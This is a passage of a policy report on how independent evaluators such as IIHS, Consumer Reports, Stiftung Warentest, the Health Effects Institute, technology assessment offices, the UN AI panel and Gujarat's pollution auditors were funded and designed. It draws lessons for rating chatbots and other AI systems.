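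The link between ratings and deaths was less clear for the original frontal test. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports lower death risks overall in better-rated vehicles, but the pattern didn't hold in every group of vehicles and was not always statistically significant. The death risk in cars rated acceptable or marginal didn't always fall between the risks in those rated good and poor.

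These studies can also show when a test has become too easy. In *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, at least three-quarters of the vehicles were already in the good range on most measurements. But the measurements still predicted drivers' deaths, so IIHS could set stricter requirements. It introduced a more severe side test in 2021.

In June 2026 IIHS estimated that improvements carmakers made in response to five of its crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024 (IIHS, 2026). Its researchers compared death rates in good-rated cars with those in other cars, then calculated how many people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. In a hypothetical example, that share rises from 10% to 90%, good-rated cars have a 12% lower death rate, and 1,000 drivers die in a year. About 1,108 would have died if the share had stayed at 10%, so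 the researchers would attribute 108 saved lives to the tests.

The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that carmakers would not have raised the share of good-rated cars without IIHS. New laws, competition and better engineering would surely have produced some of the improvement. IIHS is also judging its own work. But member insurers gave it only $600 million over those years. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, the programme would have cost about $124,000 per life saved, far less than the roughly $11 million at which the US government values preventing a death.

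### Rating software in cars

IIHS has more recently evaluated partial driving automation, which resembles AI systems in that its maker can change it after the sale. It steers, brakes and accelerates on a motorway while the driver is supposed to keep watch, but drivers tend to stop watching. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) reports ratings of the safeguards against this in 14 systems from nine carmakers. No system was rated good. Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, two systems were marginal and 11 were poor, including both of Tesla's.

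The testers tried to misuse the systems as an inattentive driver might. They covered the camera that watches the driver, looked down, took their hands off the wheel and held a foam block about the size of a phone. They also checked whether the system would work with the seat belt undone. A system had to start two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver's attention lapsing, then add a third kind or start an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds had passed. Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven of the systems did not give two kinds of warning within the first 15 seconds.

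At least one system did well in each category, so IIHS could argue that fixes were readily available and that some might need only a software update. IIHS also publishes its full *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* (2024), which lets a carmaker or a rival laboratory repeat the tests.

These ratings measure hazards, though, and no study like those in the table above supports them yet. IIHS said there was little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. A good rating would mean that a system is hard to misuse, but not that its owners are less likely to die.

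The first ratings were also more than a year late. IIHS had expected to publish them in 2022, according to Automotive Fleet. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023, before the ratings came out, and the two Tesla systems IIHS tested ran software from before the recall. The ratings therefore described a version that many owners might no longer have.

### Consumer testers who buy in shops

Consumer Reports and its German counterpart, Stiftung Warentest, sell their findings to the people who use the products. They anonymously buy the products they test, so manufacturers can't send specially prepared samples. They also refuse advertising, so manufacturers can't punish a bad review by cancelling adverts. Consumer Reports, founded in 1936, gets most of its money from members who pay for its ratings, and the rest largely from donations and grants.

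The German parliament set up Stiftung Warentest in 1964. Its staff buy goods from ordinary retailers and use services without identifying themselves. Independent laboratories run the tests to the foundation's specifications, and the foundation publishes grades from "very good" to "unsatisfactory" in magazines without adverts.

Stiftung Warentest loses income by refusing advertising, and for decades the German government made up part of the difference. The government also helped to build an endowment, a fund whose investment returns can replace an annual grant. The foundation says in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), that the endowment was complete and that 2023 was the last year of federal support. An endowment is expensive to build, but once it replaces the annual grant, a minister who dislikes a report can't threaten to cut the foundation's funding.

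Manufacturers also help fund Stiftung Warentest by paying a licence fee if they want to print its grades on their packaging. They pay after the grade is awarded, so the fee can't buy a particular grade, but companies with bad results have no reason to pay it. The foundation therefore has a small financial interest in giving good grades, and it has to keep that interest from influencing the people who award them.

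Reader-funded testers have a different bias, towards studying things their readers might buy, such as washing machines, insurance policies and perhaps chatbots. People don't buy the software that screens their own job applications or predicts whether they will commit another crime. An AI evaluator that relied on subscriptions would have to pay for testing such software some other way.

A product tester can buy anonymously and refuse adverts but still design a test badly. In January 2007 Consumer Reports announced that most of the 12 infant car seats it had tested failed in side impacts. The US road safety regulator looked at the data and found that the crashes, which an outside laboratory had run, were meant to imitate an impact at 38 miles per hour but matched one at more than 70. Consumer Reports withdrew the report about two weeks after publishing it.

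Stiftung Warentest took much longer to correct a similar mistake. In 2020 it rated a Pyrexx smoke detector as poor. It withdrew the rating years later because unsuitable test conditions had put the product at a disadvantage. By then Pyrexx had lost sales and customers' trust, according to Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026), a commentary in the security industry's trade press. A higher court in Frankfurt has ruled that the foundation is in principle liable for the consequences.

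Manufacturers deserve some remedy for a false rating, and the risk of paying damages encourages testers to check their methods. But a smaller body than Stiftung Warentest might not survive one such claim, and large companies could threaten to sue to stop accurate reports too. American courts give testers more protection. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against the loudspeaker maker Bose, which had sued over an inaccurate description in a Consumer Reports review, because Bose had not shown that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

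Both failed tests had a mistake in the physical set-up, which the manufacturer was well placed to notice. A tester can show each company the method and the measurements for its own product before publication, without letting it change the conclusions. This would take an AI evaluator a few weeks, and the evaluator would need to hold back some test messages in case the company patched only the examples it had seen.

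### Air pollution research with two opposed sponsors

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston studies how air pollution affects health. Its two main sponsors are the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets limits on pollution, and carmakers, which have to meet them. The two sides have often been opponents. Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, says in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that a 1977 law required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the companies and EPA were poor, and each side produced what he calls "dueling, defensive science". EPA's head and the companies' chief executives agreed there had to be a better way, and HEI opened in 1980.

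EPA and the main industry sponsors must both approve the members of HEI's board. The board appoints two scientific committees without consulting either. Sponsors can suggest priorities for HEI's five-year research plan, but they have no part in choosing, supervising or judging the studies.

*HEI's Research and Review Processes* describes the separate jobs of the Health Effects Institute's two committees. The Research Committee invites applications on a topic, selects the best ones with help from outside reviewers, and follows the work until the scientists hand in their final report. The Review Committee, which had no part in selecting or guiding the study, then examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the report and commentary together. It separates the jobs because people who have chosen a project and advised on it for three years will want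 it to have been worthwhile, even if they have no financial interest in it.

HEI publishes all results, including those that show no effect. Its scientists can also write for journals, but they must give HEI a full report of every analysis, including those that didn't work. HEI takes no position on policy. Greenbaum says the board worried that if HEI backed a rule, people would suspect that its later results were meant to support it.

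HEI still published wrong results under this arrangement. In 2002 scientists at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in a statistical model used in most studies of daily pollution and deaths, including a large study that HEI had funded. HEI published revised analyses of that study and of others that EPA had selected, with commentaries by special panels.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

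HEI is best known for checking a Harvard study that began following 8,111 adults in six American cities in the mid-1970s. In 1993, using 14 to 16 years of data, the Harvard researchers reported that people in the most polluted city had a 26% higher death rate than people in the least polluted one. They linked the difference to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel. A much larger study using data from the American Cancer Society found a similar pattern in 1995.

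Both studies became controversial in 1997, when the EPA relied on them to set its first limits on fine particles. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the dispute. Some critics thought the researchers had not fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise, which might be more common in dirtier cities. Others objected that a few years of pollution measurements couldn't represent decades of exposure. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted the raw data, and some argued that the public had a right to anything produced with federal money. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality and had rights of their own in data they had spent 20 years collecting.

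In April 1997 a Harvard dean, James Ware, asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it the original data. The American Cancer Society later asked HEI to include its study. HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the project. The board excluded anyone who had worked on either study, but it included Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, critics whose published doubts HEI cites in its account of the controversy.

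The panel invited scientists to compete for the work, and 13 teams applied. It checked them for conflicts of interest on both sides, such as having done research meant to support a position on the new limits, worked closely with the Harvard group, or helped write EPA's scientific review. It chose a mainly Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

It then took until March 1998 for everyone involved to sign an agreement on the data. The original researchers kept ownership of it. Krewski's team got full access but had to work in a secure computing facility, keep the participants' identities confidential, and return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers would explain their files and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the new analysis. HEI presented the plan for public comment before the main work began.

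The team first checked a sample of the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. It found a few mistakes, including some missing periods of observation in the Six Cities data. Restoring those periods added 14 deaths to the analysis but did not materially change the results.

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Cities with fine-particle data | 6 | 50 |
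| Gap between most and least polluted city (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Extra deaths in the original study | 26% | 17% |
| Extra deaths in the reanalysis | 28% | 18% |

Reproducing the results could check the calculations, but the critics' main complaint was about the assumptions, so the team changed those too. It added information that the original analyses had not used, including physical activity and marital status, and allowed for changes in smoking and body weight over time. The results barely changed, though the effect of fine particles seemed stronger among people who had not finished high school.

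Other changes to the analysis weakened the link between pollution and deaths. Pollution fell during the Six Cities study, and when the team took this into account, the link weakened substantially but remained statistically significant. In the American Cancer Society data, neighbouring cities had similar pollution and death rates. Treating them as fully independent exaggerates the amount of evidence, as would counting ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt, sent 20 times, as 20 separate tests. Allowing for this similarity reduced the estimates, and including sulphur dioxide, a gas from many of the same sources, reduced them further. Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

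HEI published the results in July 2000, more than three years after Harvard's request. Its reviewers agreed with the team's conclusion but warned that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution causes deaths. The critics had been right that some assumptions affected the results, but wrong that the finding would disappear.

Years after the HEI project, EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, revived the complaint that pollution rules depended on "secret science". Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that in 2017 another Harvard-affiliated team used data from Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, partly with that complaint in mind. The team found that fine particles raised death rates even at levels below the national limits. The HEI project had let trusted outsiders check the data, which was as much as confidentiality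 allowed, but people who distrusted those outsiders still couldn't check it themselves.

### HEI's money since 2015

In 2000 EPA typically paid half of HEI's budget and 28 vehicle and engine companies paid the rest. The two shares have since diverged. EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). In September 2025 it awarded $15 million for the five years to August 2030, according to HigherGov, a website that copies federal award records. That is 40% less, even before adjusting for inflation.

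Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA's grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, before the new grant began, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. EPA also paid $5.1 million under contracts for a separate programme on energy, so it still provided more than half of HEI's total income of $13.3 million. HEI Energy lists ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and ExxonMobil among that programme's other sponsors. HEI as a whole spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year.

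None of this shows that carmakers have gained influence over the results, since the committees still separate them from the research. But the balance between sponsors was part of the original protection, and if one side pays much more, HEI has more to lose by upsetting it. Government funders also have their own aims. The record of the 2025 grant lists protecting American car industry jobs as a goal alongside clean air.

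### What carries over to AI

The Six Cities agreement is probably the most useful model for AI, because the most important data on chatbots are also confidential. OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning could go through the same process. A panel that included critics would choose a team to work at a secure site. The team would check OpenAI's labels on a sample of conversations, recalculate the percentage, and test how much it changes under different assumptions about the detector's mistakes. The public would get the result and the methods without seeing anyone's conversations.

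Companies would have to agree to this, and Harvard agreed only when EPA, Congress and industry were all pressing for the data. Three years is also a long time to wait for findings about a chatbot. But much of that time went on choosing people and negotiating access, which a permanent body could do once instead of for every dispute.

AI evaluators can also keep changing their tests, as IIHS does. A chatbot whose developer has fixed only its responses to the published prompts is much like the SUVs that did well on only one side. Evaluators can easily check for this, perhaps just by rewording a message.

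Common Sense Media has adopted the crash-test comparison for its new Youth AI Safety Institute, but AI test results may not stay valid for as long as crash-test results. IIHS's rating of the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer applied to every Blazer built from 1995 to 2004. Duffy notes in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that AI models often gain new capabilities weekly or monthly. A chatbot's rating may therefore be out of date after the next update. This favours tests that software can run and score, with people checking a sample, over assessments that take four months.

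Harm from a chatbot also depends much more on the person involved than harm from a car crash does. A crash dummy is a reasonable stand-in because human necks break under roughly similar forces. No single test user can stand in for lonely teenagers in the same way, because the same sympathetic reply might comfort one and draw another further into a delusion. Evaluators can test several invented users, but they can't know which of them matter most until someone has studied real users.

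IIHS compared its measurements with deaths to find out which ones mattered. AI has no equivalent of the federal crash file. Police record the make of the car at a fatal crash, but a coroner investigating a suicide may not know whether the person used a chatbot, or which one. Until someone collects that information, an AI rating will be a sensible judgement about hazards that nobody has checked against injuries, which makes it closer to the 2024 driving automation ratings than to the crash tests.

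The insurers' role is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. A motor insurer pays for a large share of the damage from crashes and knows which model was involved. Losses from AI are scattered. A health insurer may pay for a teenager's hospital stay after self-harm without ever learning that a chatbot was involved. A woman whose photograph was altered by Grok to undress her probably has no policy that covers it, and a rejected job applicant bears the loss without knowing about it. Companies that insure AI developers against lawsuits are the nearest equivalent, but they lose money only when victims sue and win, so they would care much less about harms that nobody can prove than about those that lead to large verdicts.

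Without such a payer, joint funding by government and industry looks like the more realistic arrangement for AI, and HEI shows that it can last. But carmakers joined HEI because the law already required them to study the health effects of their emissions, and their own studies weren't settling the questions. Most AI developers have no comparable duty to study how their products affect people, so they have less to gain from sharing the cost of research that others would believe.

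## How have public technology assessment offices worked?

Since the 1970s, several parliaments have funded small offices that study new technologies and explain policy options to politicians. These offices mostly gather existing evidence and expert opinion rather than run their own tests, so they depend on evaluators for much of what they know about harm. Two of the best known, in the United States and Denmark, lost their public funding even though the politicians who cut it praised their work or said they had no complaint about it.

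### The steps of an assessment

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains its method in its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021). If a committee asked about chatbots for children, GAO staff would first agree with the committee on the question to study. They might look only at dangerous advice, or also at sleep, schoolwork and friendships. The wider question would fit GAO's definition of technology assessment, which includes indirect and delayed effects, but it would take longer to study and produce less certain answers.

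Next, the staff read the existing research and find experts from science, policy and industry to consult throughout the study. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, sometimes help find these experts. Some assessments also involve the people a technology affects, who in this case would be children, parents and teachers.

GAO staff may then draw up policy options. They set an objective, such as fewer children harmed by chatbots, and list several ways to pursue it, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The options might range from leaving the law unchanged to banning companion chatbots for under-16s. GAO endorses none of them. Outside experts and government agencies comment on a draft report before GAO publishes it.

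Carnegie Mellon University professor Jon Peha, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, gave a practical reason for not recommending one option. Many members of Congress don't want to be told what to do, he argued, but they do want a trustworthy account of their options. A senator who opposes a ban can still use a report that lists one. The staff still have some influence over the outcome because they decide which options to include.

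### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress relied too heavily on the president's agencies for technical advice, so it set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. One senator had complained of "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" making decisions that belonged to Congress.

A board of six senators and six representatives, each group split evenly between the parties, governed the office. The board appointed the director and could dismiss him. Only the board, a committee chair, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. The office also had an advisory council, mostly of outside experts, and assembled a separate panel of specialists and interested groups for each major study.

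The board could vote to subpoena witnesses and documents, and federal agencies had to supply information the office requested. Few AI evaluators have anything like that power. But the law barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so it couldn't have tested a chatbot itself.

Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. One of the most influential, and the most damaging to the office, was the physicist Ashton Carter's 1984 study of President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. Carter doubted that the technology could do what its supporters promised. Specialists at the missile defence programme and at Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed his technical claims. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan.

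The office's director asked three analysts to review the study. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. The review might have been more convincing if the director had included a qualified supporter of the plan. The Health Effects Institute, for example, put known critics on its Six Cities panel. Heritage acknowledged that the office seemed to control quality as carefully as other congressional agencies did. It mainly objected to papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed.

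The accusation of bias persisted, and Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that many Republicans saw the missile work as evidence that the office favored Democrats, although both supporters and opponents of a policy often cited its reports. Splitting the board evenly between the parties couldn't fully dispel the suspicion, because Democrats had dominated Congress for most of the office's life and so chaired most of the committees that requested studies.

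The most common criticism was that the office was too slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. The office tried to help sooner with briefings, testimony and short papers. Yet in its early years, some critics had complained that it produced too many short analyses.

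Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own budget. The House never formally appointed its members of the board that term. Ron Packard, who led the subcommittee responsible for the office's budget, said the office had "good, solid professionals" but other agencies could do the same work. Amo Houghton, the Republican who would have chaired the board, called the office an "impartial 'honest broker'", according to a press account in Princeton University's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. He proposed moving most of its staff to the Congressional Research Service and cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million, but the final law did not include his plan, and the office closed in 1995.

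Packard argued that the office duplicated other work, so it's hard to tell how much the suspicion of bias contributed to its closure. The suspicion at least left the office with fewer defenders in the new majority. Congress never repealed the 1972 law and could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted $6 million to reopen it in 2019, but the final budget didn't include the money.

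### What GAO has done in its place

Congress asked GAO in 2001 to try a technology assessment. GAO published its first in 2002 and has had a permanent programme since 2008. It published only 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019, then created a larger science and technology team.

GAO's main study of harm to people from AI is *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers the environmental and human effects of generative AI. Two senators had asked for it nearly two years earlier, according to *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report* (2025), from Senator Edward Markey's office. So GAO has not solved the problem of slow assessments. Speed matters more for chatbots than it did for missile defence, because millions of people can start using a new chatbot within weeks.

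GAO described five kinds of risk to people, including unsafe systems that give false information or undesirable content. But it found it hard to make definitive statements because the technology was changing quickly and developers didn't disclose some key technical information. It offered three options for addressing human effects, which were to keep existing policy, to encourage the use of existing risk frameworks, and to share good practice and set standards. None of these would require developers to supply the missing information. A legislature that wants better assessments of harm therefore needs either someone else to produce the evidence or a law that gives its own office access to it.

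More recent work covers narrower subjects. In March 2026 GAO reported on how AI can expose personal data and found gaps in how federal agencies handle privacy, according to the Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GAO staff held a multi-day meeting of experts for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, and drew up 16 policy options. A legislator with little time may want to know which three matter most.

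GAO is much bigger than OTA was, so Congress can't easily close it to save money. But its size also draws its technology staff into disputes about other subjects. In June 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's funding by about half, but Congress didn't adopt the cut (Bloomberg Government, *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure*, 2025). In 2026 a House committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, to cut GAO's funding by a quarter and to stop it from suing when a president withholds money that Congress has approved, according to Roll Call. By November a new bill would have raised GAO's budget by nearly 6% (Heller, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, 2026).

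The same month, President Trump's nomination of Eric Ueland to run GAO also became controversial. A Senate aide said the nomination had bypassed the process through which both parties in Congress help pick GAO's head (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*, 2026). These fights seem mostly about federal spending, but a cut or a partisan director would affect the AI studies as well.

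### Denmark and Germany

The Danish parliament created the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 and gave it a permanent legal basis in 1995. The Board advised parliament and tried to start public debate. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, compiled by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, describes the Board's unusually broad idea of expertise, which treated users, workers and ordinary citizens as sources of knowledge alongside scientists.

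In late 2011 the Danish parties agreed to close the Board and spend its money on research. The research minister, Morten Østergaard, told parliament in a written answer, *Svar på L 79* (2012), that all parties had backed the deal and that it was no criticism of the Board's work. Directors of similar offices abroad protested in an open letter (EPTA, 2011) that credited the Board with a leading role in the field. Parliament still repealed the Board's statute in June 2012.

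The Board survived by becoming a non-profit foundation that sells its services. Østergaard insisted that it compete for work on the same terms as anyone else. The foundation expected a turnover of about €1.2 million a year and planned rules to prevent clients from influencing the results. It merged with another organisation in 2023 and now calls itself Democracy X. It has about 50 staff, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *DEMOCRACY X*.

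In 2026 Democracy X is asking citizens to discuss their hopes and concerns about an AI assistant for Danish public services, and the principles that should guide it, as part of the work of a government AI taskforce (EPTA's *Citizen labs for a an AI based digital assistant*). The government already plans to introduce the assistant, so the participants can probably influence its design more easily than they can question the need for it. An office with its own money could have started by asking whether the assistant was needed.

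In Germany, the research committee of the parliament, the Bundestag, chooses the topics for parliament's technology assessment office, and the party groups try to agree on them. But the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a research university, runs the office under contract, so the researchers don't work for the politicians who read their reports. The need for agreement can exclude a topic that one party dislikes, but it also gives every party a reason to take the result seriously. The office has operated since 1990, and EPTA lists a current German project on the potential and risks of AI agents.

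### Consensus conferences

The Danish Board became known abroad for methods such as the consensus conference, in which ordinary citizens question experts and write a report. It used citizen participation on subjects such as climate change and genetically modified food, according to Vetenskap & Allmänhet's *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011). A conference on companion chatbots for children would work roughly like this:

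1. The organisers appoint a planning group from different sides, perhaps a child psychiatrist, someone from a developer and a parents' representative, to check that the briefing material is fair.
2. They invite a large sample of adults and choose about 14 of the volunteers, aiming for a mix of ages, occupations and regions. Nobody on the panel should have a professional stake in the subject.
3. The panel meets for two weekends to study the briefing, write its own questions and help choose the experts who will answer them.
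4. At a public meeting over several days, the experts answer and the panel cross-examines them.
5. The panel writes its report in private, looking for conclusions that all its members can accept.
6. It presents the report in public. The experts may correct factual errors but can't change the conclusions, and the organisers send the report to parliament and the press.

A panel of fourteen citizens can help with questions that data don't settle, such as which kind of fairness matters more in a program like COMPAS, or how much evidence is enough to start testing remedies, but it can't discover whether chatbots make self-harm more common. In a report the Congressional Research Service cites, Richard Sclove criticised OTA for giving the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, when even choosing what to study involves value judgements. A citizen panel makes some of those judgements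 openly. Its members may also ask about things the specialists overlooked, such as what happens to a child when a company shuts down the AI companion she talks to every night.

But the panel is too small to represent everyone. About half of all randomly drawn panels of 14 people would include no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). People harmed by chatbots are probably rarer still, so the organisers should invite some of them as witnesses. The organisers also influence the result through the briefing and the list of experts. Seeking agreement can also hide a minority's objections.

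### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to summarise research on the opportunities and risks of AI. The Secretary-General proposes a shortlist, and the Assembly appoints the members for three years. They serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. Like GAO's assessments, their reports are not supposed to tell governments what to do.

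The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on July 1, about three months after the panel's first meeting. The members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They reviewed existing studies instead of doing their own. They concluded that chatbots reinforcing users' beliefs have been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and that sexual deepfakes disproportionately harm women and children. The panel called the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic". Its first full report is due in 2027.

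UN News (2026) describes the panel as "fully independent", but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder backed by technology wealth, but doesn't give the amounts or conditions. It lists members' countries but not their employers, and includes no declarations of their interests. Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel warns about developers assessing themselves, then relies heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do. They stress that none of this shows that anyone has captured the panel.

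Their criticism of the panel's independence from governments is a little too strong. The panel says that it had full discretion over the content and that the UN staff who helped with drafting answered to it on substance. But outsiders can't check these assurances without a record of how the panel reached its conclusions. Dignum discloses that she sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

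The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the obvious comparison.

| | UN panel on AI | Climate panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of scientists | General Assembly appoints them from a shortlist | An elected scientific bureau picks authors, mostly from governments' nominations |
| Preparation | Three months for the preliminary report | Several years, with outside experts and governments commenting on drafts |
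| Governments' control of the text | None, according to the panel | They approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
| Members' interests | No individual declarations in the report | Confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews |
| Disagreement | "Broad consensus", which no member has to endorse in full | Authors state how confident they are in each main finding |

When governments approve a text line by line, they can't easily disown the findings later, but they can remove what they dislike. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped emissions by countries' income from a summary, though the charts stayed in the full report. The AI panel can write more freely and much faster, but governments can more easily ignore its work because they had no part in the wording.

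Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods, its disagreements and its members' full declarations of interest, and want donors to pay into a common pool. The panel could publish the declarations almost immediately, so that readers could check whether its members have conflicts of interest.

### Close to power or far from it

An office close to a legislature has advantages that a private evaluator can't easily get. Politicians are more likely to read its reports because they asked for them, and the law may let it demand documents. But it depends on one funder, and OTA and the Danish Board each lost their funding in a single round of budget decisions. The Danish Board, now a foundation, can survive losing any one client, but it can study only what somebody will pay for, and few organisations will pay to learn that their own AI system harms people.

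The German office is close to its parliament and has stayed open, so closeness doesn't always lead to closure. Three offices are too few to show what made the difference. Political division may have mattered as much. EPTA reports that Danish politics had split into two blocs in the decade before the Board closed, and that members of parliament asked for far fewer hearings in its last five years. When parties stop looking for common ground, they have less use for a shared set of facts. Distance from a legislature doesn't guarantee trust, since the UN panel answers to no single legislature and still has to show who might influence it.

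Politicians could choose what an AI evaluator studies without controlling its funding or the wording of its reports. For instance, a legislature could fund the evaluator for ten years at a time and give the largest opposition party the same right as the majority to request studies. At OTA, opposition members had to go through a committee chair or the board. If they could request studies directly, whichever party won the next election would already have used the evaluator and might be less inclined to close it.

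## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

The best evidence that payment changes what an evaluator reports comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 factories, then compared those factories with the rest.

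### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. They did so even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

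To check the reports' accuracy, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements without warning. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors working under the ordinary system had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit.

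At the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. About six months after the last audits, the factories' emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, gives this as a 28% fall. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. That fits the way the regulator punished offenders. It usually threatened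 to close a factory or cut off its power when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but seldom did so for small breaches. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution when the factory was not their client, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

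The Gujarat experiment can't show which change made the difference, or whether central payment works on its own, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. There were too few factories to test each part separately. The pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but no randomly chosen group got everything except the bonuses.

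### Why an auditor might lie

A simple model shows why the parts probably needed each other. An auditor finds a factory over the limit. An honest report will lose the factory's repeat business, worth *F*. A false report keeps that business, but the regulator will detect the lie with probability *p*, and detection will cost the auditor *L* in lost certification, pay or reputation. For an auditor who cares only about money, honesty pays only when:

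*p* × *L* > *F*

If repeat business is worth $500 to an evaluator and being caught lying costs it $5,000, the regulator has to catch more than one lie in ten to make lying unprofitable. At a detection rate of 2%, a false report gains $500 for an expected loss of $100. The regulator could catch 20% of lies, which raises the expected loss to $1,000, or stop the factory from choosing its evaluator, which reduces the value of repeat business to almost nothing.

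| Change in Gujarat | Effect in the model |
| --- | --- |
| Random assignment | *F* falls, because a factory can't rehire a lenient auditor |
| Flat fee from a central pool | *F* falls further, because a factory can't cut or withhold the money. The higher fee also raises *L*, since an auditor who is struck off loses more |
| Repeat measurements | *p* rises |
| Bonuses for accuracy | *L* rises by up to 17,500 rupees per audit |

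The model leaves out the cost of doing the work, *C*. An auditor who invents a reading saves that cost, so honesty pays only if *p* × *L* exceeds *F* + *C*. Even if *F* is zero, an auditor whom nobody checks can take the flat fee without doing the work. Independence from the client removes the reason to flatter it, but auditors also need to be checked if they are to have a reason to measure anything. Any secret payment from the factory would also have to be added to *F* + *C*.

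Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from the organisation that helped fund the experiment, reports that the state introduced random assignment and set fees in 2015. By 2019 it had not introduced repeat on-site measurements. According to J-PAL, factories still pay for their audits, at a fixed price. The state has therefore reduced *F* without the planned increase in *p*, and the experiment can't show how well that works.

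In August 2025, India's national government issued its own audit rules, which also assign auditors at random. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, criticises the rules for letting a government official's report override the auditor's and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the new system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits.

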